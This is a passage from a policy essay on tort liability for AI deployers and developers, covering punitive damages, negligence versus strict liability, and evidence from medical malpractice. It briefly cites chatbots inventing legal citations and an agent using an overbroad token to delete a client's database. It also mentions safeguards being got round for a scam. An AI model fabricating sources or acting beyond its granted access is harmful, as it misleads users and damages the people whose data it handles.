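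To see how such an award would work, suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of an ordinary $2 million failure, and a one-in-ten-million chance each year of a $100 billion disaster with the same underlying cause. The expected harm from the disaster is $10,000 a year. Ordinary failures happen on average once in a hundred years of operation, so the award for each would have to include an extra $1 million to cover that harm. If the chance of disaster is really one in a million, the extra amount is $10 million. A jury would have no past disasters from which to estimate the chance, so the award would depend on which side's expert it believed.

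Companies might also prevent the small failures and leave the large risk alone. In an online reply to this objection, Weil calls it a "potential Goodhart problem", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Weil would award the damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the large risk. This meets the objection in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate how much those precautions reduce the large risk.

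Van der Merwe and colleagues would mostly use tort law to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for the most advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability should have the leading role because it deals directly with the main problem. Weil concedes in the summary that these proposals are controversial, and says most of the opposition comes from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political chances. Weil has not given up the proposal. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil in February that combined the punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

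The proposal covers deployers as well as developers and would treat careless and reckless deployers alike. It would probably add little to what the small firm in the running example owes, since an agent confined to one client's records can hardly cause a catastrophe. It would matter much more for a deployer that gave a highly capable agent control of a laboratory or a power network.

### Whether carelessness deserves punishment

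So far the size of the penalty has depended only on its effects. But punishment also expresses blame, and some philosophers of law deny that people deserve blame for risks they never noticed. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people are culpable only for the risks they knowingly choose to impose on others without good enough reason. Someone who has forgotten a danger has made no such choice, and nothing in their mind at that moment would prompt them to remember it.

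Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd reached a more qualified conclusion in a 2011 article, *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*. They examined five explanations of why negligence might be blameworthy, and found that each applies to some cases but none applies to all. One is that a person may knowingly break a rule about precautions without thinking of the danger it guards against. This would justify blaming a technical director who knows that company policy requires a separate backup and doesn't bother to make one, but not blaming Crane for failing to realise that a token for managing web domains could also delete a database.

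H. L. A. Hart had defended blaming the negligent half a century earlier, in an essay he reprinted in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He thought blame should depend on whether people could have done better. In his view, a court should ask whether the defendant failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal abilities would have taken, and then whether this defendant was able to take them. Hart's example is a workman on a roof who throws materials into a busy street without looking. The workman may not have thought about passers-by at all, but he could easily have looked.

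Hart's answer is convincing for precautions as simple as looking down, but less so for a two-person firm that fine-tunes a model without knowing that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Its owners might fail Hart's second test because they couldn't recognise the danger. But owners who lack the skill to judge an agent may still be able to see that someone else should judge it. Giving an agent access to a client's only copy of its records without asking anyone who understands such systems seems much like throwing slates off a roof without looking down.

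These philosophers' arguments don't rule out compensation, since the victim has lost $2 million whatever the firm deserves. They apply to prison and to punitive damages meant to express condemnation. When the defendant is a company, such damages may punish the wrong people. Visscher reports Polinsky and Shavell's argument that shareholders and customers often end up paying, while the employee who was to blame may pay nothing.

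The multiplier also raises a fairness problem. Suppose five small firms are equally careless, each causes a $2 million failure, and victims succeed against only one. Under the full formula, that firm pays $10 million and the others pay nothing. All five faced the same expected liability beforehand, which is enough for deterrence, but the unlucky firm in effect pays for the other four. Raising q avoids this. If a duty to keep logs increased q from 1/5 to 1/2, ordinary compensation would be enough to make the firm in the running example take care, and courts would not need to punish firms for failing to notice a risk.

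### What American courts can award

The U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a car buyer had won $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages because BMW had not disclosed that the car had been repainted. The Supreme Court threw out the punitive award as grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is already substantial, punitive damages might be limited to an equal amount.

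In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which was decided under maritime law, not the Constitution, the U.S. Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill to the amount of the compensatory damages. An appeal had already lowered the jury's punitive award to $2.5 billion. According to LexPlug's summary, this one-to-one limit applies to reckless conduct but not to malicious or intentional harm. Visscher notes that the Court acknowledged larger awards may be justified when wrongdoing is hard to detect, but this spill was not. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, criticise the Court for turning the median ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in past verdicts into an upper limit, and find no sound scientific basis for that limit.

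With q at 1/5, the full formula gives $8 million in punitive damages on top of $2 million in compensation, a ratio of four to one. That ratio is in single digits, but a court might consider $2 million substantial and limit the ratio to one to one. The firm would then pay $4 million in total, far less than the $10 million under the full formula but more than the $3.3 million needed to make it take care. With this cap, the firm still has enough reason to take the precautions as long as q is above 1/6.

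*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. A lawyer therefore could not ask for $10 million on behalf of all the victims who never sued, and would have to argue instead that this plaintiff's own claim had only a one-in-five chance of success. Weil's damages seem more vulnerable to challenge, because they charge the defendant for a disaster that has not happened to anyone.

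Most careless deployers will never face damages close to these limits, because states such as Hawaii don't allow punitive damages for mere inadvertence. A legislature could still raise the penalty by writing a multiplier into a statute, as Congress did in antitrust law, where successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss. The firm in the running example would then owe $6 million, enough to make it take care as long as victims won their claims after more than one in nine failures. Tripling damages would also make the firm more willing to pay for a wasteful audit, so the multiplier would work best alongside a clear list of the precautions that a deployer has to take.

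## Predicting the response from medical malpractice evidence

The calculations so far assume that people weigh a precaution against the consequences of skipping it, but careless people often don't. A technical director who leaves a token where an agent can read it probably hasn't weighed a $2 million award against the trouble of moving a file, so it is hard to see how a $4 million award would have helped. If this inattention argument is right, a penalty can deter a reckless deployer, who knows about the risk, but not a careless one.

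The usual reply is that the penalty influences whoever decides beforehand how the work will be done. A surgeon doesn't choose to leave a sponge inside a patient, but a hospital that expects to pay for forgotten sponges can have a nurse count them before the surgeon closes the wound, which helps even when the surgeon is distracted. The precautions in the running example are similar because somebody decides once a year whether to pay for them, and the limits on the agent then hold even when nobody is thinking about them.

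Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, expect liability for users of AI to work partly in this way. Hospitals might reorganise their operating rooms, training and work schedules, and buyers might ask for products that are easier to use safely. They cite their own research on American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. Caps were associated with a 15% drop in medical device patents, and the drop was largest in fields where malpractice claims were most likely. They infer that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits wanted fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes. However, patents are only an indirect measure of patient outcomes, and the most valuable patents did not decline.

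### Asking people what they would do

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, tested whether the threat of a lawsuit deterred more than 700 first-year law students from risky behaviour. The students read about risks such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets, and rated how likely they would be to take them. Each student was randomly given one of four versions: no legal consequences, a possible criminal fine, a possible lawsuit, or no mention of the law. The possible fine made students much less willing to take the risks, but the possible lawsuit had no statistically significant effect.

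John Goldberg, reviewing the experiment in 2013 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that the lawsuit version also told students there were "no laws or rules against" the behaviour. Cardi and colleagues presumably wanted to rule out criminal punishment, but a student could have read this as permission to go ahead and pay for any damage. In Cooter's terms, the students may have been responding to a price, whereas negligence law forbids carelessness.

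The students in Cardi's experiment were also predicting their own behaviour, with no money at stake. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports experiments with real payments and over 200 people, in which participants who shared liability with a group could be just as likely to cause harm as those who faced no liability. That may show only that sharing a penalty weakens it. Cardi's students also each made a one-off decision alone, whereas according to the reply to the inattention argument, a penalty should matter when someone writes the safety rules for a company, such as a boat hire company.

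Drivers are often inattentive, and some places have nearly abolished lawsuits over the accidents that result. Under no-fault schemes, insurance pays accident victims regardless of who was to blame. In a 2015 Jotwell review, Nora Freeman Engstrom notes that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such schemes, while others, using American data, found no effect. The question remains unsettled after about a dozen studies. Drivers also have their own safety to protect, unlike a deployer whose agent endangers strangers.

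### Soldiers who cannot sue

Medical malpractice is mostly negligence, so malpractice suits are a large test of whether liability deters careless people. American law also provides something close to an experiment, because active-duty members of the military cannot sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and anyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

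Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate what happens when patients cannot sue their doctors. Their data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and they focused on hospital inpatients. They measured the difference between service members treated on base and off base, then subtracted the same difference for people who could sue in both places, to remove any difference between the hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members moved to hospitals where they could sue.

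NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less care overall and 22% less diagnostic testing, and Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. The extra care given to patients who could sue therefore looks like defensive medicine, meaning treatment that protects the doctor from a lawsuit without doing the patient much good.

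NBER also cautions that military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, which affects their reasons for ordering tests, and that service members are healthier than most patients. Using the study to answer the inattention argument raises another problem, because Frakes and Gruber can detect what doctors do differently from one patient to the next, but not the routines that a hospital applies to everybody. A military doctor probably follows the same checklists for a soldier and the soldier's husband. If the husband's right to sue led the hospital to adopt those checklists, they protect the soldier too, and the comparison misses their effect.

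Defensive medicine can also mean doing less. In a second study, of 1,016,606 births in military families, Frakes and Gruber found that caesarean sections were about 4% more common where doctors were immune from lawsuits. Gruber told MIT News, in *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"*, that doctors who worry about harming someone by acting may hold back. Since doctors in effect earn more for a caesarean, the threat of a lawsuit may have offset a financial incentive to operate too often.

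### When states limit lawsuits

Most other researchers have studied what happens after a state changes its law. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) compared outcomes within the same county over time, using millions of American births between 1989 and 2001, when 25 states changed the relevant rules. Caesareans, induced labour and complications rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and fell after states restricted joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants.

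Both reforms shield some defendants, but they had opposite effects. Currie and MacLeod argue that a cap reduces what doctors risk by making mistakes, whereas the other reform mostly protects them from paying for other people's mistakes. A doctor who is liable mainly for their own errors benefits more from being careful. As a check, they looked at complications that doctors cannot prevent and found no change.

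But they found little effect on the babies' health, and later researchers have often failed to find the effect on caesareans. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists five studies that detected no effect of caps on caesareans, either overall or in an important group of patients. Births are also an awkward test of care, because fees influence the choice of procedure too.

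*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best evidence that liability prevents injuries. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped damages for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black compared hospital records from these states with records from 26 states that did not introduce caps, using 22 measures of preventable harm from 1999 to 2010. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that such harm increased by 10% to 15% after the caps.

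Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, gives the later estimate as a 16% rise in injuries, alongside a 31% fall in malpractice payouts per doctor. If the caps caused both changes, that would be a substantial response from a profession with many other reasons to be careful.

The increase came gradually, and Engstrom quotes Zabinski and Black as saying that the extra mistakes were usually not fatal. Studies that look only at deaths, or only at the first year or two, could therefore miss it. But the evidence comes from only five states, and something else may have changed in their hospitals at about the same time. Zabinski and Black also relied on billing records, which leave out some injuries.

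### Thirty-seven studies and an argument about counting

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals gave better care where they faced a greater risk of malpractice liability. The studies were published or released between 1990 and 2019 and include those by Currie and MacLeod and by Zabinski and Black. Some studies appear in more than one row.

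| What researchers measured | Studies | Found no sign of deterrence | Found some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and outcomes in childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths of other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the last column overstates the evidence. One of the childbirth studies counted there found a significant effect in only 2 of its 23 statistical models, and running enough models will produce a few significant results by chance. Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

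Needleman objects that a statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect. For example, suppose that 1% of patients suffer some injury and that weaker liability raises the number of injuries by 16%. A researcher comparing 10,000 patients under each level of liability would expect 100 injuries in one group and 116 in the other. But chance alone often produces a gap of 15 between groups of that size, so the researcher would probably report no significant difference. To detect the effect four times out of five, the researcher would need about 65,000 patients in each group.

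Needleman goes further and says that in all but one of the studies of legal reform, the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell. That is hard to reconcile with the results that Mello and colleagues list, several of which point significantly the other way. Small samples can't explain every null result, since one came from a study of more than two million births.

Researchers can also classify the same effect in opposite directions. Complications fell after states restricted joint and several liability. Mello and colleagues count this as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limited what defendants could owe. Currie and MacLeod count it as evidence for deterrence, because the reform tied each doctor's liability more closely to that doctor's own care. Currie and MacLeod's reading seems better, because deterrence depends on how much a doctor saves by being careful,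 and taking more care doesn't spare a doctor from paying for a colleague's mistake.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering damages reduce the use of many services and mostly don't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals generally favour caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that null results are hard to interpret and that few of the older studies correct for a bias that can arise when states change their laws at different times.

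Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, followed doctors in a Chinese city after patients sued their hospitals. The doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. Doctors in departments that had nothing to do with the lawsuit reacted too. Within ten weeks, all of them had returned to their usual practice.

### Why liability reaches doctors so weakly

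Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. So roughly one negligent injury in 60 leads to compensation. If victims of the small firm's agent did no better, the firm would save $20,000 a year by skipping its precautions and add only $1,000 a year to its expected liability. It would need to owe more than $40 million per successful claim before the precautions were worth buying. (People with $2 million losses presumably sue more often than the average patient, so the real figure would be lower.)

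With a chance of payment that small, doubling the award would add another $1,000 a year, which no sensible firm would spend $20,000 to avoid. The economic model would predict many of the null results from medicine, so they are poor evidence that careless people ignore penalties they are likely to pay.

Claims also fall on the wrong people. Sage and Underhill (2020) write in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that liability won't improve doctors' behaviour unless doctors believe that good care prevents lawsuits. Many don't seem to believe this. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, 31% of American doctors have faced a malpractice claim, and more than 70% of claims end without payment. A doctor who sees colleagues sued after treating patients properly may conclude that lawsuits are bad luck, and order an extra scan just to have it on record.

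Insurance removes most of the remaining financial threat. Currie and MacLeod explain that insurers set a doctor's premium by specialty and area, so a claim rarely raises that doctor's own premium. Doctors who are sued still lose time, sleep and reputation. The Chinese doctors reacted about as strongly when their hospital won as when it lost, and Fang and colleagues conclude that they were responding more to the distress of a lawsuit than to its cost. If deployers are similar, making lawsuits more likely would affect them more than raising awards would, though much of their response might be defensive.

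Courts have traditionally set the standard of care by what other doctors usually do, so a doctor is not negligent for skipping a precaution that the whole profession skips, however large damages awards are. Greater liability can bring doctors who fall short up to normal practice, but it gives the profession little reason to improve on that practice. The American Law Institute has recently recommended more attention to patient safety, but *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* predicts that many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

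Changing the standard of care may do more than changing the size of the penalty. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a 2016 study by Frakes and Anupam Jena of states that began to hold doctors to a higher standard. Several measures of quality improved in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where it was already good. This is another reason for a legislature dealing with careless deployers to publish a list of required precautions before raising the penalty.

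Even a clear standard and a certain penalty would not prevent every injury. Mello and colleagues point out that some medical errors are momentary lapses that neither the doctor nor the hospital could have guarded against by conscious planning. The inattention argument holds for those lapses. How many of them occur in AI deployment depends on how much a firm relies on human attention, for example by asking a tired employee to approve 300 agent actions an hour.

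### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have been penalising lawyers for careless AI use since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty was for bad faith, because the lawyers had vouched for the opinions after the court questioned them.

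Judges have tended to go easier on lawyers who didn't check their citations than on those who were warned and carried on. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief and fined two lawyers $3,000 each. A senior barrister in Australia had to apologise for citing invented judgments in a murder case. A federal appeals court dealt with the problem again in 2026 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. But in *United States v. Cohen*, where nobody had shown bad faith, the court imposed no sanction.

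The number of known cases has still risen steeply. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of them, had recorded several hundred worldwide by the end of 2025, compared with a handful in 2023. The count depends on how many lawyers use AI as well as on how careful they are, so it can rise even if fines make careless lawyers more careful, as these invented figures show.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
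|---|---|---|
| Briefs written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Briefs found to contain invented citations | 200 | 800 |
| Share of AI-written briefs | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,250 |

The count quadruples while the rate falls by 60%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share than they did in 2023. A falling rate wouldn't prove that sanctions work either, since newer models may produce fewer invented cases. A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of briefs from courts that fine heavily and courts that don't. This is feasible because an invented case, unlike most harm from AI, is easy for a stranger to detect years later.

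The fines are small. Suppose checking a brief's citations costs $300 of a lawyer's time, an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of containing an invented case, and the court notices half of them. A $5,000 fine then adds $25 to the expected cost of not checking, so a lawyer who checks only to avoid the fine would be wasting $275. If anything deters lawyers from skipping the check, it must mostly be embarrassment, angry clients and the risk of a malpractice suit.

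Restrepo and colleagues describe how a careful lawyer can still miss an invented citation. The chatbot produces several pages of sound analysis, and the lawyer finds that the first few citations are correct, then relaxes just before the invented one. Their mathematical explanation of why chatbots behave this way uses a deliberately simplified model, but the danger of growing trust doesn't depend on that explanation. Telling lawyers to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much. A firm could instead refuse to file any brief until someone has looked up every citation in a legal database, much as surgical teams count sponges.

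Ignorance is also becoming a worse excuse. Early offenders often claimed they didn't know a chatbot could invent cases, but since 2024 several American bar associations have told lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. The notice might remind lawyers to check their citations, and it would help researchers estimate the missing usage rate.

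### How far AI deployers resemble doctors

Patients may never learn that a complication was avoidable. Leaks of personal details are just as easy to miss, but a deleted database is not. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to how deployers will protect privacy than to how they will guard against deleting data.

Deployers also have their own versions of defensive medicine. They can add disclaimers that nobody reads, buy audit certificates that cost more than the harm they prevent, or withdraw a useful service from the people most likely to complain. A charity that uses a chatbot to help tenants facing eviction might shut it down after one bad answer, leaving them with no advice at all. This would be like the Chinese doctors turning away high-risk patients, but it would look like an improvement if we counted only chatbot errors.

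Following custom protects doctors from liability, but it mostly doesn't protect other businesses. Judge Hand ruled in 1932 that tug owners could be at fault for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. A deployer likewise can't be sure of escaping liability by showing that everyone else also gives their agents unrestricted tokens, so liability can do more to improve ordinary practice than it can in medicine.

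Doctors also start from a higher level of care than AI deployers. They train for years, need a licence and meet the people they might hurt, while anyone can deploy an agent without training or a licence. Frakes and Jena found improvement only where care had been poor, which suggests that the same legal pressure could improve care more among deployers than among doctors. This is a guess from one study in another field, but it is at least as reasonable as assuming that deployers will respond as little as doctors.

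Deployers also choose precautions differently from doctors. Doctors make a new judgment about every patient, and may be tired for some of them. A deployer can remove an agent's power to delete records once, and the setting applies to every later task. This makes a deployer more like a hospital. Mello and colleagues expect hospitals to respond to liability more than individual doctors do, because hospitals face more lawsuits, their insurance premiums depend on past claims, and they can change how a whole department works. The researchers therefore suggest moving liability from doctors to hospitals.

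A large company with many agents fits that description, but the small firm in the running example will seldom have a failure of its own. Its owner will learn about liability mainly from other people's lawsuits, and if the owner reacts as the Chinese doctors did, the worry may fade within weeks. A warning that includes instructions for changing the setting is more likely to work, because the owner has to pay attention only once.

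## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

Even if liability works as intended and every deployer takes reasonable care, the small firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million failure. The victims bear that loss under a negligence rule, while the firm bears it under strict liability.

The choice also affects how many agents firms deploy. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, found that both rules can persuade people to take care, but that only strict liability gives them a reason to limit how often they engage in a risky activity. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and a driver who pays for every injury will go out only if the trip is worth that risk, while a careful driver who owes nothing may go out on a whim. With businesses, the effect comes through prices. Under negligence, careful taxi companies owe nothing for their remaining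 accidents, so competition keeps fares too low and people take too many taxis.

Economists call the precautions on each trip the care level, x, and the number of trips the activity level, y. If a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of care, and l(x) is the expected harm from each trip, the best outcome for everyone is the one that maximises

a(x, y) − y × l(x).

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the expected harm, y × l(x), and so maximises a(x, y) − y × l(x), which is also the social objective. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care pays no damages and maximises a(x, y) alone, adding trips until another would bring no further benefit.

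### A deployment that isn't worth having

The firm in the running example now gets an offer from another client. The agent, the precautions and the risk would be the same, but the job would earn only $30,000 a year before the cost of precautions. The table assumes that the firm takes the precautions and pays in full whenever it is liable.

| Per year | Original job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before precautions | $60,000 | $30,000 |
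| Cost of precautions | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm that remains | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's gain under negligence | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm's gain under strict liability | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

Under negligence, the firm accepts the new job because it makes $10,000 from it, although the job leaves the world $10,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the firm would lose $10,000, so it declines. A job like this is worth doing only if it earns more than $40,000, and under negligence the firm has no reason to check whether it does.

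Raising the award for negligence from $2 million to $20 million would not change the firm's decision, because it would still take its precautions, owe nothing and earn its $10,000. A firm with 100 such jobs a year would make $1 million while causing, on average, one $2 million failure. Deterring careless deployers as strongly as reckless ones can't reduce this harm, because the firm is neither careless nor reckless. On each job, penalties for fault can remove at most $40,000 of the original $60,000 in expected harm.

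Under strict liability, even a careful owner has to pay compensation after a failure, just as a careless or reckless one does.

How much the choice of rule matters depends partly on who the victims are. In Shavell's model, negligence works well when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they will pay less for a riskier service. A client who knew that even a carefully run agent would cost it $20,000 a year in expected losses would offer $20,000 less, and the firm would turn the job down. A client who underestimated the risk would offer too much, and the people whose details are in the client's records have no say in the price.

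Under negligence, a court could discourage the new job by requiring more care than the reduction in harm justifies. Shavell finds that a somewhat excessive standard is usually best if courts can't control activity directly. If the court required another $15,000 of checks, the new job would lose the firm $5,000, so the firm would drop it. But the firm would also have to spend the extra $15,000 on the original job, which was already worth doing.

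Combining negligence with a tax on the activity avoids that waste. Shavell notes that this combination can produce the right result. A charge of $20,000 a year on each job would lead the firm to decline the new one. But to set the tax, the regulator would have to estimate in advance how much harm a careful deployment still does, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm that occurred.

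### Whether to deploy at all

Courts rarely call it negligent just to take on something like the $30,000 job. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of someone who runs a person over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Shavell argues that this is because courts don't know enough to decide how many miles a person ought to drive.

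Ramakrishnan thinks this limit matters less for AI. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground where doing so creates a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also argues that releasing a dangerous model can count as a lack of care in the business of releasing models. People generally accept the ordinary risks of driving, but nobody has agreed to accept a model that might steal or encourage suicide. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that such behaviour was impossible to prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

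These cases show that courts can condemn an activity that is plainly too dangerous. They are less helpful with the $30,000 job, which would be acceptable at $41,000 but harmful at $39,000. To tell the difference, a jury would need the firm's accounts and a good estimate of the remaining risk.

Courts also overlook many precautions. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, describes a construction firm that keeps using an old crane because it expects that nobody could prove it needed a newer one. Deployers face similar choices, such as how carefully an employee reviews the agent's proposed changes. Suppose the small firm could pay someone $3,000 a year to review them carefully. This would cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.7% and prevent $6,000 of expected harm. If no court would ever notice the omission, negligence gives the firm no financial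 reason to spend the money. Strict liability does, and it also removes the incentive to buy an audit certificate just to impress a court.

### What strict liability can make worse

If clients know the firm will pay for all their losses, they have less reason to protect themselves. Suppose a client could halve the loss from any failure by keeping its own backup for $4,000 a year. With a 1% risk of failure, the backup saves $10,000 in expected losses. A client who bears the loss will buy it, but one who expects full compensation may not. Courts can reduce the award when a client has been obviously careless, but they will struggle to decide how often the client should have made copies or how many records it should have given the agent.

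Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and losses can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because the firm and the client would each have to bear the whole loss. In the later article, Shavell argues that victims' incentives usually matter less, partly because people try to avoid injury whether or not someone will compensate them. Shavell accepts that this argument is much less convincing for property damage. Deleted records are closer to property damage than to personal injury. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, points out that an experienced researcher can check whether a source cited by a chatbot exists, though this takes effort and perhaps expertise. But someone whose address leaks from a company they have never heard of can't do much to prevent it.

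Strict liability can also stop useful deployments. If the $30,000 job brought $15,000 a year of benefits to people who pay the firm nothing, it would leave the world $5,000 better off, but the firm would still decline it. Ramakrishnan treats this as the main objection to strict liability for developers, because general-purpose models help many people who never pay for them. He quotes Shavell's answer, which is to combine strict liability with a subsidy, but doubts that a government could design one precisely enough. A developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses will want its model to refuse questions about doses, even if it receives a large general subsidy.

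The objection applies to a charity that answers tenants' questions for free. It seems weaker for a firm that manages a client's records, because the firm's fee reflects much of the good it does.

Another danger arises when victims often fail to get compensation. Suppose that the firm pays the $2 million in 40% of the failures for which it is liable. The table gives the firm's expected yearly cost, including precautions.

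| Rule | Skips the precautions | Takes the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict liability | $24,000 | $28,000 |

Under negligence, the firm takes care because spending $20,000 on precautions frees it from liability altogether. Under strict liability, the same precautions only cut its expected payments from $24,000 to $8,000, so it does better to skip them. It would also accept the $30,000 job, so switching from negligence to strict liability would replace a careful deployment with a careless one.

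Victims should succeed more often under strict liability, though, because they don't have to prove fault. If they were paid after more than half of failures, the firm would take care and turn down the $30,000 job. A court could get the same result by raising the award to $5 million if only 40% of victims succeed.

Strict liability gives even careful firms a reason to hide failures. Activity logs can help a firm defend against a negligence claim by proving that it limited its agent properly. Under strict liability that proof is no defense, and the logs may help victims show that the agent caused their loss. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about developers, who might release a model's weights partly because victims find it harder to trace harm to a downloaded copy. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore has more reason to require logging.

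Victims who don't have to prove fault also have less reason to uncover what the firm did wrong, and that information helps distinguish careless deployers from reckless ones. The prospect of punitive damages still gives victims some reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan notes that the first lawsuits against AI developers already contain detailed accusations, including that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

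### Is AI abnormally dangerous?

American judges can already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example. The third Restatement reduces the older list of considerations to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

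Weil argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a company can follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous. Weil expects that under negligence, a developer that had run the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone got round its safeguards and used the model for a massive scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. Strict liability would give the company a reason to act on what its engineers know, and Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Weil accepts that these rules could slow innovation, but only where the expected harm approaches the benefits.

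Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which models are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power network on its own might qualify, but the answer is less clear for one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code. Ramakrishnan thinks any sensible answer requires weighing the danger against the reasons for release, which courts already do in negligence cases. Highly capable models may also become common enough to fail the Restatement's test.

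But Ramakrishnan would change negligence law, which protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim even if the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover an agent that does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, the jury could also infer negligence without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it took care.

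If the malfunction rule applied to deployers, a client whose database an agent had wiped would no longer have to work out which precaution was missing, so careless firms would pay more often. A firm that could prove it had taken care would still pay nothing, and would still have a reason to accept the $30,000 job.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence law to encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Even if Calo is right about the courts, a legislature convinced by Weil's case could impose strict liability by statute.

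### Thousands of small deployers

Weil and Ramakrishnan write mainly about a few companies that train the most advanced models. Thousands of small firms deploy those models, and the common usage condition could exempt most of them from strict liability. Shavell explains that an activity can count as common if a large fraction of the community does it, or if it is pervasive, as with a gas company's pipes. Courts have found crop irrigation, firework displays and even the transport of hazardous substances to be common.

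Shavell considers this exemption a mistake. A firm deciding whether to accept a job compares its earnings with its expected liability, and the number of other firms doing the same work doesn't affect that comparison. If strict liability would stop one firm from taking a job that costs society $10,000 a year, it could stop 1,000 firms from taking such jobs and save $10 million a year. Shavell found no other country with this exemption. French courts, for example, have held the owner of a delivery truck strictly liable for hitting a child.

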